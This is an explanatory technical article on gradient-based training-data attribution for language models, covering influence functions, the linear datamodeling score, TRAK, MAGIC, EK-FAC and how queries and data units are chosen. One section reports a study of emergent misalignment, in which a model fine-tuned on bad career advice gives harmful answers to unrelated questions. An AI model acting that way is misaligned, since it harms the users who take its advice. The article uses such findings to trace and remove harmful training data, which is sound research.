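# Tracing a language model's behaviour to its training sequences: gradient-based attribution and the ordered training stream

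## What attribution asks, and how a language model receives its data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each piece of a model's training data contributed to something the model does. For a language model, this might be recalling a fact, repeatedly giving a false answer, or achieving a certain accuracy on a whole test. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source attribution library, states the goal as determining the causal effect of each training item on the behaviour. Researchers use these estimates to find mislabelled examples, trace unwanted outputs and choose better training data.

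Much of the current work goes back to Koh and Liang (2017), who adapted the influence function from robust statistics to neural networks. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) divides attribution into three choices: the behaviour, the unit of training data that receives a score, and the measure of influence that connects them. The behaviour must be expressed as a number, such as the model's loss on one chosen answer, and this number is called the query. The unit is most often a single training example, which for a language model is usually a training sequence, a fixed-length block of text.

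### How training turns text into parameters

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters, written $\theta$. It takes in text as tokens (words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss on a text $x$ of $T$ tokens is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that in fact came next:

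$$L(x;\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter alone grew slightly:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_1}, \dots, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_p}\right)$$

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest training procedure, averages this gradient over a small group of training sequences, the batch $B_t$, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the length of the move:

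$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t, \qquad g_t = \frac{1}{|B_t|}\sum_{x \in B_t} \nabla_\theta L(x;\theta_t)$$

Most attribution methods use these gradients. If the gradients for a training sequence and the query point in similar directions, a training step on the sequence will also have changed the model's behaviour on the query.

Language-model developers rarely use plain SGD. A common choice is AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter between steps, one of the gradient and one of its square:

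$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1} \quad\text{and}\quad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda\theta_t\right)$$

The hats mark a small correction for the fact that both averages start at zero, $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and the term $\lambda\theta_t$ (weight decay) shrinks every parameter a little at each step. The averages matter more for attribution, because they carry the effect of a batch past its own step. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, values that Quirke and colleagues use in one of their experiments, a batch still has a little over a third of its original weight in the average gradient ten steps later, and in the average square a thousand steps later. So how far a given sequence moves the parameters depends on which batches came before it. This is partly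 true of SGD too, since every gradient is taken at the current parameters, but AdamW's updates also depend on the two averages, which a copy of the parameters alone does not include.

The Pythia family illustrates how a document reaches this procedure. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes these 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text. A tokenizer converts each document into a list of token numbers, and the preparation software ordinarily adds a marker at the end. A user's bug report, *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled* (markschoene), gives this marker's number as 0 in Pythia's tokenizer and finds no such markers in one released copy of the data. Packing then joins the documents end to end and cuts the result into training sequences of 2,048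 tokens, regardless of where documents begin, so one sequence may hold several documents or part of one. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points out that a token can attend across a document boundary, so the end of one page can serve as context for the start of an unrelated one. The data loader puts 1,024 sequences into a batch, and the optimizer, here Adam, takes one step on it. After 143,000 steps the model has received just under 300 billion tokens. The training software saved 154 checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters at a given step: one before training, ten in the first 512 steps and one after every thousand steps. The training stream is all the training sequences, in the order and batches in which the model received them.

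### Text that caused an output and text that supports it

"Attribution" has two meanings in research on language models, and methods for one work poorly for the other. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls them corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution means finding a source that matches or supports the output, as a citation does. The model need not have trained on that source, and the same source would corroborate the same sentence from a different model. Contributive attribution means estimating how the output, or the loss on it, would differ if the model had trained without a given source in its training data, so the result is specific to that model.

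OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, matches a model's response against its training data on a very large scale. It searches all the public training data of the institute's OLMo models, which for the largest model comprise 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search is quick because an index holds every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that follows it. For each starting point in the response, the software looks up the entire rest of the response in this index. It will almost never find all of that text, but the entries on either side of where the text would be include the longest match in the corpus, so one lookup is enough. The software then drops any match that lies inside a longer one, keeps the spans whose tokens are jointly the least common, and fetches up to ten documents for each span. It ranks the documents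 by BM25, a standard search-engine formula that rewards shared words, especially rare ones. For responses averaging 458 tokens, Liu and colleagues measured 4.46 seconds for the search and retrieval.

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code with renamed identifiers. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank (the average of one divided by the position of the first correct result) was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method's, because each renamed identifier splits an exact match in two. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that matched spans don't explain how a model combined several sources into one answer.

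Liu and colleagues themselves warn readers not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the output or as supporting evidence for it. An exact match supports only the output's wording, because a document can contain the same eight words and go on to deny them. The warning about evidence is therefore compatible with the scheme of Worledge and colleagues, who list exact match among the corroborative tests.

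The sources disagree on whether matching text is at least a fair guide to causes. Liu and colleagues rely on the heuristic that training examples which share wording with an output are likely to have influenced it. Quirke and colleagues hold that similarity in wording or meaning usually doesn't predict influence. In an example from *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), a model answers "Egypt" when asked which country is home to the largest pyramid. It may have learned this from one text that places the largest pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. Neither text states the answer, so a search for supporting sources could miss both, even though the model might have got the question wrong without them.

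Park and colleagues also ran the experiment that bears most directly on the disagreement. They fine-tuned a language model of 300 million parameters on a set of short abstracts, each annotated with the facts that it states, and chose 50 questions that the model then answered correctly. They removed some abstracts, fine-tuned again from the same starting point and measured the fall in accuracy on those questions, averaging over eight models. Accuracy fell by 12% when they removed the abstracts that stated the facts, by 10% when they removed those that BM25 ranked as most similar to the questions, and by 34% when they removed those that TRAK, their gradient-based method, picked out. BM25 was better than TRAK at finding abstracts that state the fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.77 against 0.42. The model and the set of questions were small, and fine-tuning is a much shorter process than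 pretraining, the long initial run on general text. Still, the comparison rests on actual retraining, and its results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the text that best matches a question is the text that mattered for the model's answer.

Evidence from a larger model supports the same conclusion, but less directly. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched all 365 million passages that their model of 8 billion parameters had seen in pretraining. BM25 was again better at finding passages that state a fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 against 0.338 for their gradient-based method, TrackStar. They then trained the finished model for one further step on a retrieved passage, which raised the probability of the answer by an average of 2.11% for TrackStar's passages and 0.83% for BM25's. Retraining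 without the passages would have taken too much compute, and the one-step test favours TrackStar, which ranks passages by gradients taken from the same finished model. Chang and colleagues also found that the passages TrackStar ranks highest are more likely to state the fact as models grow and train on more tokens, so the gap between the two kinds of attribution may be narrower in larger models than in the one that Park and colleagues used.

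### The leave-one-out effect

The plainest way to define contribution is to take one example out and train again. Write $S$ for the training data, $\theta(S)$ for the parameters that training on $S$ produces, and $f$ for the query. The leave-one-out effect of example $z_i$ is

$$\Delta_i = f\big(\theta(S \setminus \{z_i\})\big) - f\big(\theta(S)\big)$$

If the query is the loss on a correct answer, a positive $\Delta_i$ means the loss is higher without the example, so the example was helping. Attribution scores usually estimate the effect of including the example, which is $-\Delta_i$. Sign conventions differ between methods, so comparing scores requires care. Deng and colleagues describe a positive score as reinforcing the behaviour. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, however, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) read a positive value as harmful, because their formula gives the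 change in test loss when the example is given more weight.

Nobody can compute this effect for every training example of a large model. The direct method needs one retraining per example, as Zhu and Cangelosi note. Each standard Pythia model was trained on 143,000 batches of 1,024 sequences, or about 146 million sequences. Applying the method to one such model would take about 146 million further training runs, each over almost 300 billion tokens. Even then, chance variation between runs could hide the effect of a single sequence. The Shapley value, a more thorough measure that averages an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the data, would need $2^n$ training runs for $n$ examples, according to Quirke and colleagues.

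Practical methods therefore approximate leave-one-out effects from one training run or a few. Most also assume additivity, meaning that removing a group of examples has roughly the summed effect of removing each one alone. This assumption can fail even in a simple case where a fact appears in two near-identical sequences, because removing either one may change almost nothing while removing both changes a great deal.

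### The linear datamodeling score

Since the individual effects are out of reach, researchers need another way to check the approximations. Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which tests predictions about large groups of examples. It uses $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training data, all the same size. For each subset, the attribution method predicts the query by adding up the scores $\tau_i$ of the examples in it. The experimenter then trains a model on the subset and measures the query. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the measured and predicted values:

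$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{i:\,z_i \in S_j}\tau_i\big\}_{j=1}^{m}\Big)$$

An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 is the score expected by chance. Treating the examples outside each subset as removed gives the same LDS, because the predicted effect of removing them differs from the sum above only by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking.

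Suppose there are four subsets. The method predicts that they rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on the query, and after retraining the observed ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4. The rank differences $d_j$ are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2. When there are no ties, Spearman's formula gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

Four subsets are far too few for a real test. Park and colleagues suggest using 100 to 500 retrained models, and they average the score over many queries. The LDS uses only ranks, so it doesn't penalize a method whose scores are all a thousand times too large.

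In practice, scores vary widely. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data. MAGIC, which differentiates the query through every step of training, reached an LDS of 0.98. TrackStar, which uses only one checkpoint and compresses its gradients to save space, reached 0.18. To differentiate through every step, MAGIC must repeat the training run with the same sequences in the same order, so using it on a model that someone else trained requires knowing that order.

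An attribution study then runs roughly as follows:

1. Write the behaviour as a query, and decide what change to the data the study is about.
2. Obtain the checkpoints and as much of the training stream as the method needs.
3. Choose the most accurate method that the budget allows, and compute a score for each training sequence.
4. Test the scores against retraining, on a smaller model if necessary.
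5. Read the top-ranked sequences, then remove or alter them and train again to see whether the behaviour changes.

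## Stating the question: behaviour, change to the data, and unit

Suppose a language model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, and a researcher wants to know which training data is responsible. The researcher first has to choose a number to measure the behaviour and a hypothetical change to the data whose effect the scores should predict. The prediction may be about this one model or any model trained with the same recipe, and the scores may be for single tokens or groups of documents. Two studies that differ on any of these choices can rank the same data differently without either being wrong.

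### The query

The simplest query is the model's loss on the target answer, here $-\log p_\theta(\text{Sydney}\mid q)$ for the question $q$. The trouble is that many kinds of text lower this loss. Text that taught the model to answer such questions with the name of a city makes "Sydney" likelier, but it makes "Canberra" likelier too. A difference between the two answers removes much of this shared part:

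$$f(\theta) = \log p_\theta(\text{Sydney}\mid q) - \log p_\theta(\text{Canberra}\mid q)$$

The gradient of $f$ is the gradient for one answer minus the gradient for the other, so whatever the two gradients have in common cancels. A training sequence may still score high either because it made "Sydney" more likely or because it made "Canberra" less likely. Scoring the two terms separately distinguishes these cases.

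Both queries depend on the exact wording of one question. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue that a single prompt pulls attribution towards training text with similar words or syntax, even when the researcher cares about something broader, such as flattery or harmful advice. One remedy is to average the query over many prompts, so that features peculiar to one phrasing count for less. The attribution method still needs only one query gradient, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. However, a sequence that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the rest scores zero, so averaging misses its effect.

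Kowal and colleagues propose querying the model's internal activations instead. They take a direction $v$ in the activations $a_\ell$ of one layer, for example one that separates "evil" responses from ordinary ones, and use $f_v(x;\theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta)$ as the query. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on four datasets, each half harmless and half harmful or mistaken, then removed the top-ranked examples and trained again. Removing the examples ranked highest by this query changed the model's "evil" score more than removing those ranked highest by an ordinary influence function, and the ranking took about as much computation. The method requires a direction that tracks the behaviour. With a poor direction, the ranking would measure the examples' influence on something else.

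### Behaviours that only a judge can score

Some behaviours have no target answer. A researcher can recognise harmful advice but can't list in advance every form it might take. An automated judge, usually another language model, can grade each output, but its grade isn't a differentiable function of the graded model's parameters. Even where a correct answer exists, loss on it can be a poor measure of success. *NICE Data Selection for Instruction Tuning in LLMs with Non-differentiable Evaluation Metric* gives the example of code generation, where a program succeeds if it passes its tests, and uses a policy gradient, which doesn't require a differentiable metric.

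The policy gradient comes from reinforcement learning. Let $r(y)$ be the judge's reward for output $y$, and take the expected reward over the model's own outputs as the query. The parameters affect this expectation only through the probabilities of the outputs, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

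No derivative of the judge appears on the right-hand side. Bergson, the library of Quirke and colleagues, estimates this quantity with a loss called Dr. GRPO. The researcher samples $G$ outputs for the same prompt, the judge rewards each one, and the software weights each output's log-probability gradient by its reward relative to the group's mean $\bar r$:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

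If four outputs receive rewards of 1, 2, 8 and 9, the mean is 5, and subtracting it gives weights of −4, −3, 3 and 4. This leaves the direction of the expected gradient unchanged but greatly reduces the noise from features that all the outputs share.

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow field becomes harmful in others. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then sampled ten answers to each of 44 unrelated questions and had a judge model rate them from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned). They weighted each answer by its rating minus the average for its question, which cancelled what all ten answers had in common, such as being in English or giving advice. A positive weight means an answer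 was rated above that average, so the sign has to be flipped to find the data that promotes harm.

About 45% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. When Paulo and colleagues removed the fifth of the data with the highest influence scores and retrained, the rate fell to about 40%. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth raised it to almost 55%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. They got similar results when they used half the questions for the query and all of them for the evaluation, which is some evidence that the scores weren't tied to particular prompts.

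The method needs outputs that differ in the behaviour under study. If every output for a prompt gets the same reward, all the weights are zero and the prompt contributes nothing. The judge rated more than 95% of OLMo 3's answers before fine-tuning as aligned, so a query built from that model would have contrasted mostly acceptable answers with one another. The query also reflects any bias in the judge's ratings. Paulo and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.9 between their judge's ratings and those of a second model, which rules out a bias peculiar to their judge but not one that both models share.

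### The change to the data

Attribution scores predict what would happen if the data were different, so the researcher has to say in what way. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, give a convenient notation. Every available example $i$ has a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training: 1 if the example is in the training set, 0 if it is not. Write $F(w)$ for the value of the query after training with weights $w$, and $w^{-i}$ for the same weights with example $i$ set to zero. The leave-one-out effect is then the first of three quantities that researchers often run together:

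$$\underbrace{F(w^{-i}) - F(w)}_{\text{removing an example}}, \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\partial F(w)}{\partial w_i}}_{\text{reweighting it slightly}}, \qquad \underbrace{F(w') - F(w)}_{\text{replacing the mixture}}$$

In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, a position paper without new experiments, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction and warn that an estimate of one effect is not evidence for another. Gradient methods estimate the derivative at weight 1. To predict a removal, they extend it in a straight line to weight 0, which is accurate only if the effect stays proportional to the change in weight over that range.

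An invented example shows how far the answers can differ. Suppose the loss on a fact is $e^{-s}$, where $s$ is the total weight of the training sequences that teach it. Suppose also that two sequences teach it equally well, each with weight 1, so $s = 2$.

| Change to the data | True change in loss | Prediction from the derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one sequence's weight by 0.01 | −0.0013 | −0.0014 |
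| Replace one with a sequence half as effective | +0.088 | +0.068 |
| Remove one sequence | +0.233 | +0.135 |
| Remove both sequences | +0.865 | +0.271 |

The derivative predicts the effect of the small change almost exactly but misses more than two thirds of the effect of removing both sequences. The same can happen in real training. Ilyas and Engstrom computed the derivative exactly, but their predictions were still less accurate when they dropped 20% of the data than when they dropped 1%.

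An experimenter who removes a training example must also decide whether to leave the batch one example short, put another example in its place, or run fewer steps. When Paulo and colleagues removed a fifth of their data, repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the number of steps constant made almost no difference. With much smaller datasets, repetition mattered a great deal. One pass over 1% of the data produced little misalignment, while repeating the top-ranked 1% for the full number of steps produced most of the misalignment that the whole dataset did.

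A sequence's high score for past influence is not in itself a reason to train on more data like it. Matlin and colleagues point out that text that helped form an ability may be redundant once the model has it, and that other text may become useful only after the model has learned what it builds on. The value of adding data therefore depends on the checkpoint, the rest of the mixture and how much training remains.

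### This model or the average model

Training the same recipe twice usually gives two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. $F(w)$ is then a random quantity, and no attribution method can predict its exact value from the data alone. Ilyas and Engstrom make this precise by splitting the expected squared error of a prediction $\hat F(w)$ into two parts:

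$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat F(w) - F(w))^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\hat F(w) - \mathbb{E}[F(w)]\big)^2}_{\text{reducible error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(F(w) - \mathbb{E}[F(w)])^2\big]}_{\text{irreducible error}}$$

The reducible error is the distance between the prediction and the average outcome, and a better method can bring it to zero. The irreducible error is the variance between runs, which is the same for every method. If a recipe gives a loss of 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 3, and it still has an average squared error of two thirds.

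Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by changing the question. They fix the initial parameters, the data order and every other source of randomness, so that the weights $w$ alone determine the trained model. $F(w)$ then equals its expectation, and the variance is zero. In the example, if the fixed run ends with a loss of 4, a method can predict 4 exactly. They call this single-model attribution. The question is how this particular model would have turned out with different data, whereas the usual question is about a new model trained from scratch. Someone investigating a false answer from a released model normally wants the single-model version.

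Fixing the run also lets us ask how an example's effect depends on when the model saw it. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) define an example's influence as the effect of deleting it from the one step at which the model received it, with all other batches unchanged. Under this definition, two copies of the same text at different steps can have different effects. The ordinary influence function gives both copies the same score because it uses only the finished model. In the paper's illustration, an early text on quantum computing matters less to the final model if many similar texts follow it.

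The reason to average over training runs is that one run's result may be an accident. *f-INE* (2025) shows that scores from three common methods (influence functions, TracIn and TRAK) change considerably when the training data is reshuffled. A developer who plans to delete some data and train a new model will get a different shuffle, so they need to know the typical effect. Averaging single-model answers over many runs gives that effect, as Ilyas and Engstrom note, but nobody can recover the answer for a particular model from the average.

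Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, set out to explain the whole distribution of outcomes. The usual average effect compares the mean of the query after training on all the data with its mean after training without one example. But removing the example may also change the variance, and the Wasserstein distance can measure the difference between the two distributions (roughly, how far one would have to move the probability in one to obtain the other). In a small regression problem, they found one training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the outcome far less certain. A ranking by average effect put a different point first. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they likewise confirmed by retraining that removing certain examples changed the variance while hardly moving the mean.

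Their framework also offers an explanation for the poor agreement that earlier researchers found between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining. The effect of one example is tiny compared with the variation between training runs. Suppose that removing a sequence shifts the average loss by a hundredth of the standard deviation $\sigma$ between runs. The difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, so reducing it to half the shift takes 80,000 runs with the sequence and 80,000 without it. A weak correlation in a test with a few retrained models may therefore come from noise in the test rather than a fault in the scores. The same noise would hide a bad method equally well, so this defence has limits.

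### The unit that receives a score

Because a sequence's loss is the sum of its tokens' losses, any method that scores a sequence by a dot product with its gradient gives it the sum of its tokens' scores. This sum is hard to interpret when unrelated documents are packed into one sequence. For example, a sequence of 2,048 tokens might contain 1,700 from a travel page about Sydney and 348 from a quiz that names Sydney as Australia's capital. If the travel page contributes 1 to the score and the quiz contributes 5, the sequence scores 6, and a reader who skims it will probably attribute the score to the travel page. If the two documents contributed 5 and −5 instead, the sequence would score zero, which would hide both contributions.

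Summing token scores within each document gives a better idea of where the influence lies, but the sum is not quite the effect of deleting the document. Deletion would also change the gradients of later tokens in the sequence, because they can attend to the document. If the data were then repacked, the boundaries of later sequences would move too.

Larger units, such as all pages from one site or all texts on one subject, suit decisions about which sources to include. Matlin and colleagues warn that broad groups can hide opposing effects and recommend scoring the unit the developer intends to change.

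Developers who can filter individual tokens can use token-level scores to choose very selectively which ones to remove. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on text containing biosecurity knowledge and scored every token for its effect on a biosecurity test. When they filtered out the highest-scoring 10% of tokens and retrained, the loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they filtered out a random 10%.

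Matlin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic output in a Pythia model of 160 million parameters. Deleting the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but also worsened perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts ordinary text, by 21%. The document scores combined contributions from toxic passages with those from common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues then subtracted the query gradients of non-toxic text, picked out dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, and penalised those tokens during training. This affected only 2% of tokens and cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. Because the second method changed the query and the treatment of the data as well as the unit, the experiment doesn't show how much of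 the improvement came from scoring tokens.

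## Scoring from a single checkpoint: influence functions and their approximations

Once a researcher has chosen a query and a unit, the simplest way to score the training data is to use only the finished model. The influence function does this by estimating how the final parameters would have differed if one training example had been weighted slightly more or less, and from that, how the queried behaviour would have changed.

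### The derivation

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, assume that training found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i;\theta)$. They give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$, which moves the minimum to

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta\big[R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z;\theta)\big]$$

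The gradient at a minimum is zero. Write $\delta$ for the shift $\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ and $H$ for the curvature matrix $\nabla^2 R(\hat\theta)$. Over a short distance, a gradient changes by roughly the second derivative times the distance, so

$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \epsilon\nabla L(z;\hat\theta) + \big[H+\epsilon\nabla^2 L(z;\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

The first term is zero because $\hat\theta$ is itself a minimum. The term $\epsilon\nabla^2L\,\delta$ multiplies two small quantities, so Koh and Liang drop it. Solving for the shift gives $\delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$, and the query $f$ changes by its own gradient times that shift:

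$$\frac{df}{d\epsilon} = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\hat\theta)$$

Each example has weight $1/n$ in the average, so removing one means setting $\epsilon=-1/n$. The estimated leave-one-out effect is therefore

$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

The training example's gradient is its push on the parameters, which is large when the model predicts the example badly. The inverse curvature converts this push into movement, which is small in directions where the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply and large where it is flat. The query gradient then converts the movement into a change in the behaviour. The sign has the same meaning as for the exact leave-one-out effect, so if $f$ is the loss on a correct answer, a positive result marks a helpful example.

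The middle factor, the inverse curvature, can change the sign of a score. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and scored the training images for their effect on a test image of a 7. Without the inverse curvature, every training 7 looked helpful and every 1 looked harmful. With the full formula, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful.

Fitting a mean shows how the estimate can miss. Take $n$ numbers and the loss $\frac12(x_i-\theta)^2$, whose minimum is the mean $\bar x$. The gradient for a number $x$ is $\bar x-x$ and the curvature is 1, so the formula puts the shift from removing $x$ at $(\bar x-x)/n$. The exact shift is

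$$\frac{n\bar x-x}{n-1}-\bar x=\frac{\bar x-x}{n-1}$$

With the numbers 1 and 3, removing 1 raises the mean from 2 to 3, but the estimated shift is 0.5 instead of 1. At $n=100$ the estimate is only 1% too small. The whole error arises because the derivation ignores the fact that removing a number also removes its share of the curvature. Including that term gives the exact answer here. With millions of examples this error would be negligible, so the problems with language models have other causes.

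One difficulty is size. The smallest Pythia model has 70 million parameters, so its curvature matrix has 4.9 quadrillion entries and would take up about 20 petabytes. Koh and Liang never build the matrix. They compute the single vector $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once per query and take its dot product with each training gradient. To find the vector they use an iterative method, LiSSA, which needs only products of the curvature matrix with a vector:

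$$r_j = \nabla f + (I-H)\,r_{j-1}, \qquad r_0=\nabla f$$

For one parameter with curvature 0.5 and a query gradient of 1, the successive values are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the answer of 2. With a curvature of 0.01, the same procedure takes about 300 rounds to come within 5%. Large networks have many such flat directions, and each round takes at least as much computation as a gradient.

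### Damping, and what the damped formula estimates

The derivation also assumes that the model has converged and that its curvature matrix has an inverse. Large networks violate both assumptions. A training run such as Pythia's ends after a planned number of steps, whether or not the loss has stopped falling. A network with more parameters than its data can determine has directions in which the loss is completely flat, so the matrix has no inverse. Away from a minimum, the curvature can also be negative. Where it is −0.01, the inverse is −100, so the formula predicts a large movement in the wrong direction.

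Practitioners make two repairs, which *Steering by Influence* (2026) sets out briefly. They replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which treats the model's outputs as linear in its parameters and therefore never has negative curvature. They also add a small number $\lambda$, the damping, to the curvature in every direction:

$$-\nabla f(\theta^s)^\top\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z;\theta^s)$$

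Here $\theta^s$ denotes the parameters at which training stopped. Damping limits how much the flattest directions dominate. Suppose two directions have curvatures of 10 and 0.001. Without damping, the formula multiplies them by 0.1 and 1,000. With $\lambda=0.1$, the multipliers are about 0.1 and 10. With $\lambda=100$, they are almost equal, and the ranking is close to that of a plain dot product between gradients. The choice of $\lambda$ can therefore change which sequences rank highest.

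Because of these repairs, the result is no longer an estimate of retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, worked out what it does estimate. They call this the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the solution of a different optimisation problem:

$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\theta^s)+\epsilon L(z;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

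The Bregman divergence $D_i$ penalises changes to the model's output on example $i$. With the usual language-model loss, minimising it amounts to training on the finished model's own predictions instead of the real next tokens. The last term penalises moving the parameters. When $\epsilon=0$, the best solution is $\theta^s$ itself, so the convergence assumption holds by construction, and differentiating at that point gives the damped formula. The score therefore estimates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit one example slightly less well, while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values.

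Bae and colleagues divide the gap between this estimate and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from fresh parameters, while the estimate starts from the trained ones. Second, damping keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Third, if the model had not converged, retraining also shows the effect of training for longer. The other two parts are the linear approximation and the inexact computation of the inverse. The first three accounted for most of the gap in every network they examined, including a two-layer language model, where incomplete convergence contributed most. The rank correlations below compare influence estimates with three kinds of ground truth for image classifiers trained on handwritten digits.

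| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues retrained each network only 20 times, deleting one random example each time, so the individual figures are rough, but the contrast between the first and last columns is too large to be explained by that. They conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity from the one people usually have in mind, and that the difference doesn't matter for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It matters more for understanding how a behaviour arose. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, rely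 on the PBRF but expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network during training, such as the formation of complex circuits, since slightly adjusting a finished model can't undo them.

### EK-FAC: compressing the curvature

LiSSA has to repeat its computation for every query. Grosse and colleagues instead build an approximation to $G$ that takes little compute to invert, called eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC), and reuse it for all queries. EK-FAC uses the fact that, for one token, the gradient for a layer's weight matrix is the product $s\,a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector of inputs to the layer and $s$ is the gradient at its outputs.

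The first simplification treats the layers as unrelated, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. Even one block is enormous. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so its block has about 280 trillion entries. The second simplification treats $a$ and $s$ as statistically independent, so that the block splits into two small matrices:

$$G_\ell \approx A\otimes S, \qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[ss^\top]$$

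The symbol $\otimes$ denotes the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million entries, and inverting them separately gives the inverse of the block. If $V$ is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged as a matrix, multiplying it by the inverse of the block gives $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

The eigenvalue correction reduces the error introduced by the independence assumption. The eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ define a set of directions for the layer's weights. Under the assumption, the curvature along each direction is the product of two eigenvalues. EK-FAC keeps these directions but instead measures the curvature along each one as the average squared gradient in that direction. Damping adds $\lambda$ to each measured value.

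This correction matters for text because a training sequence's gradient is a sum over its tokens. If all 512 tokens push the weights the same way, the squared sum is 512 times as large as it would be if they pushed independently. Grosse and colleagues suggest that tokens push together more in directions tied to a text's topic and more independently in directions tied to grammar, so no single rescaling would suit both.

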